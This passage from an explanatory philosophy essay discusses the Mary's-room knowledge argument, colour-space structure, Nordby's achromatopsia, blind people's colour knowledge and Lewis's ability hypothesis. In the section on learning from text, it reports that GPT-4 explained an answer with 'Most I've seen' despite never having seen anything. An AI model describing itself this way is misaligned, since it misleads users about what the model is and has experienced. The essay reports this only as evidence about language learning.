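| X, Z, Y | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Y, X, Z | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Y, Z, X | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Z, X, Y | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Z, Y, X | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |

Only the top row fits, so she can work out that X is red, Y is orange and Z is blue without anyone telling her the name of any colour.

Mary could do the same on her release. SelfAwarePatterns' *The problem with the knowledge argument* (2024) describes a scenario in which her captors show her an unlabelled spectrum, or cut it into patches and shuffle them. She could reorder the patches by similarity, and she would know that reds, oranges and yellows stand out more than greens and blues. A single patch would be the hardest test, because she would have nothing to compare it with.

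Before her release, Mary has the three names and the three distances, but no X, Y or Z. She can work out from the distances that red looks more like orange than like blue, but not what any of the three looks like. Three towns 1, 2 and 2.5 kilometres apart fit the same numbers, and so could three sounds that differ in pitch and loudness.

She can add detail until the description no longer fits any towns or sounds. It can include thousands of shades, the light that produces each one, and what people do when they see it. With enough detail, it may fit nothing in the world except human colour experience. She would then know exactly which experiences it describes, as someone can know which sealed box holds a letter without having read the letter.

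### Greys and unfelt temperatures

Mary already knows part of the colour space from experience, because black, white and grey form the line through its centre, from dark to light. She knows what it is for one surface to look lighter than another, and she can learn that a vivid yellow is about as light as a certain pale grey, while a vivid blue is much darker. That would help her name the two colours when she saw them.

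Her greys cannot help her with hue, however. In a simple colour space with the greys at its centre, a colour of lightness *L* and vividness *s* is at a distance of

√(*s*² + (*L* − *k*)²)

from a grey of lightness *k*. Hue does not appear in this formula. A colour with a lightness of 70 and a vividness of 40 is 50 units from a grey with a lightness of 40, whether the colour is red, green or blue. Even if Mary knew how far red is from every grey she had ever seen, she could not tell it from an equally light and vivid green.

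Skokowski's *Temperature, Color and the Brain* (2017) compares her with someone who has never felt the cold. This Mary lives in a room kept at 98.6°F (37°C), where nothing is ever cooler. She knows what hot coffee feels like, and she knows all of thermodynamics and neuroscience. When she walks into a room at 30°F (−1°C), she finds out what cold is like. She is not surprised to learn something, because she has often compared thinking about a temperature with feeling it and found them different.

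Skokowski says the same is true of colour. Mary already sees greys through her cones. She knows that seeing white is different from thinking about the light a white surface reflects, and that the two involve different areas of the brain. So she can predict that seeing red will be different from everything she knows about red. Skokowski counts the external property a person perceives as part of the experience, so he concludes that Mary lacks some *physical* knowledge while she is in the room.

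The analogy shows that Mary can know in advance that she is missing something, and why her greys do not supply it. Skokowski mentions a temperature of 189°F that falls in a gap between temperatures Mary has felt, and she could probably imagine it as Hume's man imagines his missing shade of blue. Cold is further down the thermometer, outside any such gap, but it does not feel like a weaker warmth, and the skin has separate nerve fibres for it. Similarly, red would depend on Mary's cone-comparing cells, which greys barely activate.

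### Inverted colours

If two physically identical people could see different colours when they looked at a tomato, Mary could not work out from any physical description which experience was the usual one. The idea that one person's red might be another's green goes back at least to John Locke in 1690. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modern version, in which a person has an inverted twin who is physically and functionally the same, but to whom ripe tomatoes look the way courgettes look to everyone else.

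The matching example limits such cases. If red, orange and blue were all equally far apart, any two could be swapped without changing which colours looked alike. With distances of 1, 2 and 2.5, someone with red and orange swapped would find that things called red differ from things called blue by 2.5 units instead of 2. Real colour space also seems to be uneven. If yellow and blue were swapped, for example, lemons would look dark. An inversion that left all judgements of similarity unchanged would need a symmetry that colour space may not have.

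This limit does not rule out two kinds of inversion. Another person's colour experiences might have qualities that nobody else's have, but differ from one another by the same amounts as ours do. Or two people might judge colours to be similar to the same degree, even though the colours as they see them are not. Physicalists have to deny that either could happen between physical duplicates.

Dennett doubts that an undetectable colour inversion even makes sense. If surgeons rewired the nerves from your cones overnight and you woke to a yellow sky, you would notice. The inversion would be undetectable only if all your reactions returned to normal while the sky went on looking yellow to you. Dennett asks how you could tell this from the sky looking blue again. People who wear goggles that turn the scene upside down can learn to ski and cycle in them, and the better they adapt, the more likely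 they are to dismiss the question of whether things still look upside down.

He concludes that once all the reactions are back to normal, there is no further fact about how things look. But the evidence from the goggles does not establish this. People may be unable to answer because they no longer remember clearly how things used to look.

If inversion is impossible, the physical description would be compatible with only one way for red to look. Mary would still be unable to imagine it, just as knowing the distances between three colours did not enable her to imagine the colours.

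### Colours as places in a colour space

Some people would say that this misunderstands what a colour quality is. If the look of red is just its place among other looks, then someone who knows the whole colour space knows everything about how red looks. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), a paper on integrated information theory, defends a general view of this kind. It claims that an experience is a structure, made up of distinctions and the relations between them, and not just something with a structure that scientists can describe from outside. But according to *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, some writers hold that qualia are intrinsic and non-relational, which would mean that red could look the way it does whatever other colours there were.

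The relational view holds that a quality is only a place in a pattern of relations. Suppose three colours look different, but each is 1 unit from the other two. All three then have the same relations to one another, so the view can't explain why they look different. The problem disappears if the distances are unequal. If red is 1 unit from orange and 2 from blue, and orange is 2.5 from blue, each colour has a different pair of distances. The relational view therefore requires either that the real colour space has no symmetries or that relations to other things, such as warmth or emotion, also count.

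If the relational view is true, Mary knows every fact about what red is, but she may still not know what it is like to see it. On the integrated information theory version of this view, seeing red means having an experience with a certain structure. Mary could understand that structure by studying a diagram of it, but this would not give her own experience the same structure.

### The argument from structure

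David Chalmers and Torin Alter have a general argument that no physical description could do better. It has three premises:

1. Physical descriptions give only structure and change, meaning how things are arranged and how the arrangement develops.
2. From truths about structure and change, one can deduce only more truths about structure and change.
3. What it is like to see red is not just a matter of structure and change.

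Mary therefore cannot deduce what it is like to see red. Learning more science of the same kind would not help, because it would only give her more structure.

The claim that physical descriptions give only structure is hard to assess without knowing what counts as physics. Today's physics is incomplete, and a future physics may use concepts nobody can yet imagine. The usual answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that even an ideal physics would recognisably be about structure and dynamics. Another objection is that matter may have an inner nature that physics leaves out, since physics describes what an electron does and perhaps not what it is. This might help physicalism if that nature counts as physical, but it would not help Mary, because her lectures would leave it out too.

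The premise about deduction assumes that ordinary scientific facts can be deduced from structure. Barbara Montero doubts this, and asks to see even one derivation, with every step written out, from purely structural facts to facts about orchids. *Is phenomenal consciousness really a special case in science?* argues that even the structures of molecules do not reduce to microphysics. If so, experience would not differ from chemistry just because it can't be deduced from physics. But the broad description Mary has already contains the chemistry and the botany, so she only needs to deduce from it what red looks like.

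Montero also thinks a conclusion can follow by reason alone even if the person reasoning does not understand it. Suppose this red patch is smaller than that blue one, which is smaller than that yellow one. Mary can deduce that the red patch is smaller than the yellow one without knowing what red and yellow look like. Perhaps "seeing red is like *this*" also follows from the neuroscience, and Mary merely lacks the concept she would need to understand it.

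The two cases differ in that the premises about the patches already contain the colour words, which Mary just repeats in her conclusion, whereas nothing in the neuroscience contains the "*this*" that her conclusion needs. Montero can reply that a person with the concept would see that the conclusion follows. But like Marianna, that person would be matching looks they already know to a structure in the description, and would have to assume that the looks and the brain states are arranged in the same way.

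Anyone who holds the relational view, that a colour is nothing beyond its place in a colour space, will reject the premise that what it is like to see red is more than structure. This disagreement is the hardest to settle. The example of the towns suggests that a structure doesn't determine what has it. A defender of the relational view will reply that the towns fit the description only because it was so short, and that a complete structure would leave nothing open.

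### What Mary might know that we do not

Daniel Stoljar thinks we can't say what Mary could deduce. She knows the complete physical truth and we don't, so some kind of physical fact that nobody has yet discovered may let her work out what red looks like. He argues mainly by analogy. In one analogy, intelligent slugs live on a mosaic of triangular tiles and tiles shaped like slices of pie, but they can detect only triangles and whole circles. They can't see how any arrangement of triangles could make a circle, so they might well conclude that circles are something extra. In fact the circles are made of the slices, which the slugs don't know about.

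Stoljar's reply is better than Dennett's in one way, because Stoljar does not have to explain how Mary would work out what red looks like. It also makes it seem less important that 82% of people said she would not know what red is like, since none of them knew what she knows. But the reply gives no positive reason to think that the missing facts exist.

Alter's answer draws on the argument from structure. We do not know the details of a completed physics, but we know it will describe structure, and more structure would not help her work out what red looks like. The slugs' ignorance is different. Slices and circles are both shapes, so a slug that learned about the slices could work out the circles by geometry.

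McClelland thinks that this answer undermines the knowledge argument. *The Knowledge Argument Is Either Indefensible or Redundant* (2019), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, presents the argument's defenders with a dilemma. If they have a reason to believe that a completed science would not entail the facts about experience, that reason is enough to defeat physicalism without the Mary thought experiment. If they have no such reason, Stoljar's objection stands and nobody should accept the knowledge argument.

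A defender could accept that the Mary example is redundant in this sense and keep it because it makes the argument from structure easier to grasp. That is reasonable only if the argument from structure has support that doesn't depend on Mary. Many people believe that there is more to red than structure because Mary seems to learn something when she sees it. Anyone who believes this for that reason cannot use the belief to show that we would still make the same judgement about Mary after the discoveries Stoljar has in mind.

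## What do people who have never seen colour know about it?

Nobody has Mary's complete knowledge, but the Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby was in a similar position. He had achromatopsia and had never seen a colour. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat* (1990), he wrote that he knew the physics of colour and the physiology of the receptors well, but that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". He added that learning from art history what colours have meant to people had not helped either.

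### What Nordby knew

Nordby still knew many facts about colours. Red looked nearly black to him, yellow looked light grey, and blue and green were greys in between. He knew that the red traffic light is the top one. As a child he memorised the colours of his clothes, because people found it funny to make him name them. He also learned that very dark glass is usually cobalt blue and slightly lighter glass is usually bottle green. Some people came to believe he could see colours. A family friend thought his only problem was that his parents had never taught him the names, and she often tried to teach him herself.

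Nordby also found ways to get information about wavelength from his rods. His first teacher hung up cards with the vowels in red and the consonants in black. He could not see any difference between the two colours until one autumn morning, when the room lights were on and the vowels looked dark grey. The lamps gave out a different mix of wavelengths from daylight. When he was about 14, he looked at a tablecloth through a red plastic salad bowl and saw the cloth's red pattern turn nearly white.

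A filter like the bowl works because it changes the single number that rods give for each light. Suppose a green light and a red light look the same to someone with only rods, and a red filter lets through 10% of the green light and 90% of the red. Through the filter, the red light has nine times as much effect on the rods as the green. Anyone who compared the views with and without the filter could tell which light was red, and with a few more filters could name most colours. Nordby thought of fixing strips of filter behind the top edge of his glasses, but never had the means to do it. The strips would have given him much of the information that cones supply, but as greys that changed from one strip to the next.

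Tricks like these can mislead even the person using them. Some people with achromatopsia told Nordby that they could read the numbers in a standard test for colour blindness, and thought they had a trace of colour vision. They were noticing that some inks were glossier than others, and could no longer read the numbers when he covered the page with shiny transparent film. Nordby once suspected that he could detect hues in a laboratory instrument, because some seemed slightly nearer than others. Two colleagues spent a day changing the hue, or pretending to, while he tried every method of guessing he could think of, but he did no better than chance.

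Nordby's testimony is good evidence that someone can have a working knowledge of colour science without knowing how red looks. It is weaker evidence about Mary, since Dennett can reply that Nordby knew only the science of his day. Nordby could tell that he was missing something because he knew that other people see a difference between red and dark grey that has nothing to do with brightness, and he could find no such difference in his own vision. An artist known as Jonathan I., who lost his colour vision after a concussion, complained that things looked dirty or washed out. Nordby never found this, presumably because he had nothing to compare his greys with.

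Nordby returned to the subject in his 2007 essay *What is this Thing you call Color*, which examines the Mary story from the point of view of vision science, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*.

People who see colour may not understand Nordby's vision very well either. He compared it to watching a black-and-white film. Mandik (2014), in *What Is Visual and Phenomenal but Concerns Neither Hue Nor Shade?*, breaks this comparison into two claims, that Nordby's vision is like ordinary night vision and that ordinary night vision is like looking at black-and-white pictures by day. The philosopher Kathleen Akins disputes both. Mandik suggests that a person could see that a mat is rectangular without seeing it as having any shade.

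That seems unlikely in Nordby's case, because he matched red to dark grey and yellow to light grey, and clearly saw differences in lightness. But a match shows only that two things look the same to him, not that dark grey looks to him as it does to anybody else.

### Which colours are alike

John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts an example in which a blind person learns to call marigolds yellow but thinks that "yellow" refers to their texture. Real blind people do not seem to make this mistake. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites Kelli, a blind child whom the psychologists Landau and Gleitman described in 1985. At four, she already knew that colour belongs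 to physical objects and that only the eyes can detect it.

Many blind people also know which colours resemble each other, for example that orange is more like yellow than like green. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper compared the similarity judgements of blind, colour-blind and normally sighted people in 1992. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, list their study among several in which blind or colour-blind people judged colour words much as sighted people do. According to the *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts, blind people also know that the colours form a circle.

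Results from colour-blind people are especially informative because researchers can show them colours as well as name them. Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021), in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, summarise findings by Shepard and Cooper and later researchers. When colour-blind people compare colour words, they arrange them along three dimensions: red to green, blue to yellow, and dark to light. When they compare patches of the same colours, they use only the last two.

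A colour-blind man can know that red and green are very different colours even though red and green patches look much the same to him. He learned about this dimension of colour space, which his vision lacks, from other people, much as Mary learns about colour space from her books. His case suggests that learning how colours are related does not make them look that way, although he knows only a rough outline of the relations and Mary knows all of them.

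It is hard to say which colours people with two cone types see. Philosophers disagree about whether they see some of the hues that everyone else sees or different hues altogether, and some colour scientists doubt that anyone can find out.

### The colours of animals

Kim and colleagues tested something more demanding than the similarities among a dozen colour words. They gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and had them sort the animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They then measured how far people agreed about which animals belonged together. In the table, 0 means no agreement, and higher numbers mean more agreement.

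| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One blind person with blind group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The sighted participants made piles by colour, such as a white pile containing the polar bear, sheep and swan, and a pink pile containing the pig and flamingo. The blind participants' piles, taken together, showed no such groups. They agreed closely with the sighted participants about the animals' habitats (0.83) and diets (0.78), so they had no general difficulty with sorting cards.

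The first column makes any one blind person's knowledge of animal colours look better than it was. Averaging over 20 people cancels out many individual guesses, so the blind group's averaged answers agreed with the sighted group much better (0.35) than a typical blind participant's answers did (0.12). The blind participants also agreed little with each other about colour, so they had not all learned the same wrong answers.

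Kim and colleagues used these results to test the idea that blind people learn how things look mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey". If so, blind people should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. The researchers had sighted participants describe their piles, and gave each feature a higher score the fewer different words people used and the more they agreed on them. Colour scored 0.47, skin texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. Colour was the easiest feature to describe, yet blind and sighted people disagreed about it most.

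Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people work out how animals look from what kind of animal they are and where they live. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. This method works badly for colour, because animals of the same kind can differ in colour, as crows and swans do. When participants sorted animals into piles by colour, the blind participants' piles slightly followed the animals' family tree (a correlation of 0.21), while the sighted participants' piles did not (0.03).

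The argument against learning from descriptions has a gap, because people don't necessarily often mention the features they can easily describe. Sighted speakers have little reason to tell each other that swans are white, since they can all see it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) took this kind of view later that year in a short article whose title begins *Sighted people's language is not helpful*. If they are right, blind people may be able to learn animal colours from descriptions but rarely hear any. A blind person who studied a list of animal colours for an afternoon could presumably sort the cards as well as anyone.

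### Why things have the colours they do

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked twenty blind and twenty sighted adults what colour various things are, why they are that colour, and how likely two things of the same kind are to be the same colour. The blind participants were less likely to know the colours of particular things, such as bananas being yellow. But they made the same judgements as sighted people about whether two things would match, for instance that two bananas are more likely to be the same colour than two cars.

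Blind participants could also give sensible reasons for a wrong answer. In an example from Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), one person said polar bears are black, because black would absorb heat and keep them warm. The physics is sound, and nobody could have corrected the answer by reasoning alone.

To rule out remembered facts, the researchers asked about imaginary objects that an explorer finds on a remote island. Blind and sighted people again made similar judgements about whether two objects of the same kind would be the same colour, so both groups must have been applying general ideas about what gives things their colours.

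Hauptman and colleagues later tested whether blind people use such ideas to estimate how *many* colours an object has. They read descriptions of 60 manufactured objects to 19 people blind from birth and presented the same descriptions to 59 sighted people online. Half were objects whose colour helps them do their job, such as a fairy tale book or fruit candies that come in several flavours. The other half included instruction manuals and painkillers. The blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a reference group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for the other 19 sighted people. Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to the first kind of object, by the same margin.

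However, the sighted and blind people explained their answers differently. One sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful. A blind person said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

These experiments refute the idea that colour words are meaningless to blind people. Blind people understand colour well enough to predict and explain the colours of unfamiliar objects. They are less reliable on individual facts, and they differ in which facts they have heard. Most know that school buses are yellow. Speed and colleagues describe a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables, but a few did not. The blind participants did not consider colour when they sorted fruits and vegetables into groups, so even those who know the colours may make little use of them.

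### Hot, heavy and sad colours

Blind people also share many of sighted people's associations with colours. When Saysani, Corballis and Corballis asked people in 2021 to place colour words on scales such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and slow to fast, blind people's answers resembled those of sighted people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judge red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

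Language is the obvious source of these associations. One line of research, which includes Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan's 2025 work on learning colour associations from language, explains them by which words occur near each other. If "yellow" and "ripe" both often occur near "banana", a listener can connect yellow with ripeness even if nobody says that ripe things are yellow. The effect is weaker for weight, perhaps because seeing colours also contributes to the association, or because people seldom talk about how heavy colours are.

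Jonauskaite and colleagues compared the emotions that 64 men with red-green colour blindness and 66 men without it associated with colours. All the men lived in Switzerland. About half of each group saw the names of 12 colours, and the rest saw coloured patches. For each colour, the men chose any of 20 emotions they associated with it and rated how strong each emotion was. The two groups' associations correlated at 0.82 for the names and 0.80 for the patches. The severity of a man's colour blindness made no difference.

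A colour-blind man may have worked out what other people would call a patch and then chosen the emotions that go with the name, so the result for the patches doesn't prove that the emotional meaning of red has nothing to do with how it looks. In an earlier study that Jonauskaite and colleagues describe, colour-blind and other people agreed 74% of the time when they chose from eight colour names, but only 52% when they grouped samples freely. In the emotion study, the associations for names and patches matched slightly better in the men with normal colour vision, so seeing the colours seemed to make some difference.

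It might be possible to teach the associations deliberately through other senses. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (Wang and Chuo, 2026) describes interviews with six young people, about 14 years old on average, who had been blind from birth. The researchers gave them an object to touch, a smell and a sound for each of nine colours. For red, these were an apple, its scent and a fire engine's siren, and for grey they were a stone, its smell and the sound of an elephant. The participants used 242 adjectives in their descriptions, with the most for orange and the fewest for purple. Fifteen young people then rated how well they knew the adjectives the researchers had chosen for each colour.

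The title claims more than this design could show, because the researchers did not measure what participants knew about colour before and after. The adjectives also seem to describe the objects rather than the colours. "Sweet" appears on the lists for six of the nine colours, including red, blue and white, for which the researchers had provided an apple, blueberries and marshmallows. Learning that red is sweet therefore teaches a person something about apples. The method might still make colour words more memorable or more enjoyable to use.

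### Learning from text alone

Some language models were trained only on text, so they can also be used to test how much about colour can be learned from language alone. Hauptman and colleagues cite studies in which such models gave the colours of common objects and reconstructed the basic layout of colour space, such as that red is closer to orange than to green.

The researchers also gave the same task to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates of how many colours an object has correlated at about 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people, which was lower than the correlation between the two groups. The researchers then compared how many more colours each group and GPT-4 gave to the first object in pairs such as the fairy tale book and the instruction manual. GPT-4 agreed fairly well with blind people on these differences (0.60), but its correlation with sighted people (0.23)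 was not statistically significant. Blind and sighted people agreed with each other at 0.51, so the model had not simply learned what blind people learn.

This version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, so its shortcomings are weak evidence of what a newer model could learn from text. Most leading models since then have also learned from images, so they are less useful for comparison with a blind person.

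When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its estimate for the instruction manual, its answer began "Most I've seen", though it had never seen one. A model that learns to continue sighted people's sentences learns to talk about colour as if it could see. A fluent and mostly accurate answer about colour is therefore poor evidence that whoever gave it has seen colour or knows what seeing it is like.

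### Hearing and touching colours

People who learn about colours only from language depend on what others happen to tell them. A device that measures colours can remove this limitation. The British artist Neil Harbisson has achromatopsia and, at 22, had an antenna fixed to the back of his skull. A chip turns light into tones. Shulman (2017) writes that Harbisson can hear colours, including some that people with normal vision cannot see. *Colorophone 2.0* is a wearable device that turns colours into live stereo sound. Its designers point out that blind people can feel an object's shape but have no natural way to sense its colour.

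How much of colour space a device conveys depends on the code it uses. If pitch rose as wavelength fell, red and violet would be at opposite ends of the scale, although they look rather similar to a person with colour vision. A designer could avoid this by fitting all the hues into a single octave, because notes an octave apart sound alike and the scale would then close into a circle. Loudness and tone quality could represent lightness and vividness, so in principle the device could give its user all three numbers that cones provide. The raised symbols that some designers add to pictures for blind visitors convey less, because they give only the name that a sighted person has chosen for each colour.

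A blind person with a good device for turning colours into tones could find out what colour a polar bear is without asking anybody. They could notice similarities between colours that nobody had mentioned, as a sighted child does. With practice they might stop noticing the tones and hear that a shirt is red, just as readers stop noticing individual letters. This would be first-hand knowledge of colours in a fairly strong sense. But such users report hearing colours, and there is no reason to think a red shirt sounds to them the way it looks to other people.

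### What would a better test look like?

In all these experiments, people could give the right answer by knowing about relations, causes or associations. Speed and colleagues asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people, how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense. The blind participants rated vision about as highly as the sighted participants (4.09 against 4.36 out of 5). But the researchers asked how *people* experience these things instead of how *you* do, because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 for vision every time. The blind participants knew a lot about other people's visual experience, but nobody took this to mean that they knew what the experience was like.

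The experiments also don't show that blind people lack knowledge of what red is like, because none of the tasks could have detected that knowledge. They do little to test the view that a colour is nothing more than its place in a colour space. On that view, a person would need to know the structure of the whole space to know what red is like, and the participants knew only fragments of it.

A better test would need someone who had never seen colour and was about to. The person would first study the description and say whether they now knew how red looks. The experimenters would then show them a single patch, with no name and nothing to compare it with, and ask whether it was red, green, blue or yellow. The patch's brightness would have to vary at random, because Nordby knew that red is dark, and its surface would have to give no clue to the colour. One correct answer would be weak evidence,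 since a guess is right a quarter of the time. If five people each saw one patch, they would all guess correctly only about once in a thousand tries.

The people most likely to take such a test are those with achromatopsia whose cones begin to work after treatment. Even if they all named the patch correctly, they might have relied on their reactions to it, as Dennett's Mary does with the banana. For example, the patch might have felt warm or alarming, and they might have read that red feels that way. Experimenters would have to ask the participants whether the colour looked the way they had expected, and rely on their answers.

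A person can respond to a colour without seeing it as a colour. Mandik describes a patient, M.S., who has achromatopsia caused by brain damage. M.S. can see shapes that differ from their background only in hue, but he cannot tell red from green.

Failure would be just as hard to interpret. The description might have left out how red looks, or the person might not have fully understood it. Or the description might have been good, but the person's brain, having never compared signals from different cones, might have produced an experience unlike anyone else's red.

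## Does she gain a skill or an acquaintance instead of a fact?

Nordby knew a lot of colour science and thought he still did not understand the true nature of colours. He may have lacked something other than a fact, although his remark makes it sound as if he lacked one. Someone can read every book about swimming and be unable to swim, or know a city's history and street plan without ever having been there. Some physicalists think Mary lacks a skill, like the non-swimmer, and others think she lacks acquaintance with red, like the person who has never visited the city. Both groups accept that she gains something real when she first sees red, but deny that she learns a new truth.

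### Imagining, remembering and recognising

Laurence Nemirow proposed in his 1979 dissertation that knowing what an experience is like means knowing how to imagine having it. David Lewis defended a similar view in a 1981 talk in Melbourne, which became the paper *What Experience Teaches* (1988). In the paper, Lewis identified this knowledge with three abilities: remembering an experience, imagining it, and recognising it when it comes again. Philosophers call this view the ability hypothesis.

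Lewis's example was the taste of Vegemite, a yeast spread. People who have tasted it can remember the taste, imagine it and recognise it later. They can also imagine things they have never eaten, such as Vegemite ice cream, and predict whether they would ask for more. In the extract that Frankish reprints in *Consciousness*, Lewis compares these abilities with recognising a C-38 locomotive by sight. A detailed geometrical description of the engine rules out every other shape, but memorising it doesn't help much when you try to identify the engine by looking. Information helps with some abilities more than others. It is all you need to open a combination lock, and it can help a beginner use chopsticks by correcting their grip, but it won't teach anyone to wiggle their ears.

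The abilities Lewis had in mind concern experiences, not coloured objects. Nordby could tell which traffic light was red, and with enough filters he could have named most colours, but he would have done so by recognising shades of grey.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, imagines a machine with two parts. One part stores information, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. The machine could store a full description of a pattern without having a template for it. When somebody shows it the pattern, it makes a template and gains the ability to recognise the pattern, but it gains no information.

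Lewis suggests that people might be rather like this machine. It is entirely physical, so its inability to recognise a pattern it can describe is no sign of anything non-physical in the pattern. An engineer could add a third part that turned descriptions into templates, but nothing guarantees that human brains have such a part.

### Phenomenal information

In Lewis's sense, information rules out possibilities. If you learn that a card from a full pack is a heart, you rule out 39 of the 52 cards it might have been. Phenomenal information would tell you what an experience is like in a way that no physics or physiology lesson could, so it would have to rule out possibilities that were still open after every such lesson.

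If Mary knows every physical truth and seeing red still rules out a possibility, then at least two possibilities must have remained before she saw red that were physically identical but differed in how red looks. Physicalism does not allow this, because it holds that the physical facts fix how red looks. Lewis wrote that for a materialist to grant such possibilities "would be defeat".

David Lewis's main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, starts from the premise that knowing what an experience is like is either having phenomenal information or having abilities. Abilities explain everything that phenomenal information would explain, and only abilities are compatible with physicalism, so physicalists should prefer the ability account.

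Lewis also thought phenomenal information would be peculiar even if physicalism were false. Lessons in a science of non-physical things would not teach Mary what red looks like either, as in Churchland's example of the dualist's lectures. People find it obvious that no lessons can teach her this, not just physics lessons. The ability hypothesis explains why the subject makes no difference, since all lessons give information and she needs an ability.

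A dualist can answer Lewis as Jackson answered Churchland, by saying that such lectures need not cover everything about qualia. But the dualist must then claim that there are facts no lesson could teach to someone who hasn't had the experience. This is a stronger claim than that some facts are not physical.

The weak step in Lewis's argument is the assumption that learning a truth always means ruling out a possibility. A person who works out that 17 × 24 is 408 learns a truth but rules out no possibility, because the product could not have been anything else. Mary might also learn a truth without ruling anything out. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, thinks most writers misread Lewis. They take him to deny that knowing what an experience is like involves any knowledge of truths, but he was using "information" in his own narrow sense. On Schwarz's reading, the ability hypothesis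 is more modest and easier to defend, but it no longer excludes the rival physicalist view that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way.

Janet Levin objected that seeing an unfamiliar colour obviously teaches people facts, such as which other colours it resembles. Michael Tye replied that the ability hypothesis allows this as long as people could have learned the same facts another way. Mary had already learned from her books that red is closer to orange than to blue, so Levin's examples do little to weaken the hypothesis.

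Lewis still had to explain why it *seems* that Mary learns a fact. He answered that people usually gain information and ability together, as when they learn to drive, and use the word "know" for the mixture. They keep using it in the rare cases where somebody gains only one.

### Staring at green

Earl Conee and Torin Alter both describe a person who cannot imagine colours. While staring attentively at something green, this person seems to know what green is like. If so, knowing what green is like does not require the ability to imagine it, and Nemirow's version of the ability hypothesis is false.

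People with aphantasia report that they cannot form mental images. They can still recognise colours they have seen before, so Lewis could say that they have enough of the three abilities. Conee's example is harder for Lewis to answer. In it, Mary has no visual imagination, and she has none of the three abilities as she looks at her first tomato. Conee thinks she still knows what red looks like, because she only has to notice the experience while she is having it.

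Nemirow replied that Conee's version of Mary, who cannot imagine colours, may also lack the knowledge of what they look like. When we say that people looking at a tomato know what red looks like, we assume they could also imagine it. Cath argues in *Knowing What It Is Like* that this shows only that the knowledge and the abilities normally go together, which Conee accepts. I think Conee is right about this. Someone staring at green can see what it looks like, and it would be odd if they came to know this only when they became able to picture green with their eyes shut.

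Cath suggests a compromise in which a person has the knowledge by noticing the experience while it lasts, and by having the abilities afterwards. Tye had defended a similar account in 2000, in which a person knows what red is like if they either are attending to a red experience and know that it is like *this*, or have Lewis's abilities. Such an account fits the cases well, but it gives up the ability hypothesis when Mary first sees red, which is the moment that matters most for the knowledge argument. Tye accepted that she learns a truth at that moment.

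Conee's other example is Martha, who is extremely good at visualising a shade halfway between two she has seen. She has seen burgundy red and fire red but not cherry red, and somebody tells her that cherry red is midway between them. Martha can now imagine cherry red, but Conee says she does not know what it is like until she actually imagines it.

Lewis might answer that Martha has only the ability to *acquire* the ability to imagine cherry red. Just as a person who can count must still count the chairs in the next room to know how many there are, Martha must work out the shade before she can call it to mind at will. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis depend on a fine distinction between having an ability and being one step away from having it.

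The philosopher Paul Raymont used cases like these to argue that knowing what an experience is like is not the same as having any of the three abilities. Memory is not necessary, since a person can know what an experience is like the first time they have it. Imagination is not sufficient, since a person like Martha may have the ability without having used it. Recognition is not sufficient either, because Raymont cites evidence that people can recognise some types of visual experience they have never had before. The knowledge can't be all three abilities combined, because each would then be necessary, and memory is not.

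Brie Gertler objects that a person can recognise experiences of red because they know what seeing red is like, and not the other way round. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* similarly argues that Mary can only gain Lewis's abilities by gaining new knowledge of what red is like. One possible reply is that Lewis's machine recognises a pattern by using its template, and we would not say that it must first know what the pattern is like. Whether this answers Gertler depends on whether the machine leaves out what makes human recognition interesting.

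### Could Mary already imagine red?

In *Mary's Powers of Imagination*, Kind argues that Mary could imagine red before seeing it, so she does not gain that ability when she sees it. People imagine dragons, trips to Mars and winning an Oscar without having experienced any of them. Mary can try to imagine seeing red too, although she will almost certainly get it wrong.

You can imagine something inaccurately and still be imagining it. Remembering requires more accuracy. If you felt disappointed by some news and now "remember" feeling relieved, you do not really remember how you felt. But if a pregnant woman imagines her son with hardly any hair and he is born with a full head of it, she still imagined him. In Kind's view, Mary likewise imagines red, even if what she pictures is closer to grey, because red is what she intends to imagine.

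The obvious repair is to say that Mary gains the ability to imagine red *correctly*. Hugh Mellor proposed something similar in 1993. He pointed out that someone who imagines that sugar tastes like salt does not know what sugar tastes like, so to know what an experience is like, people must imagine it in a way that makes them recognise it when they have it. Paul Noordhof objected that people can only recognise what they have already come across, and replaced "recognise" with "identify".

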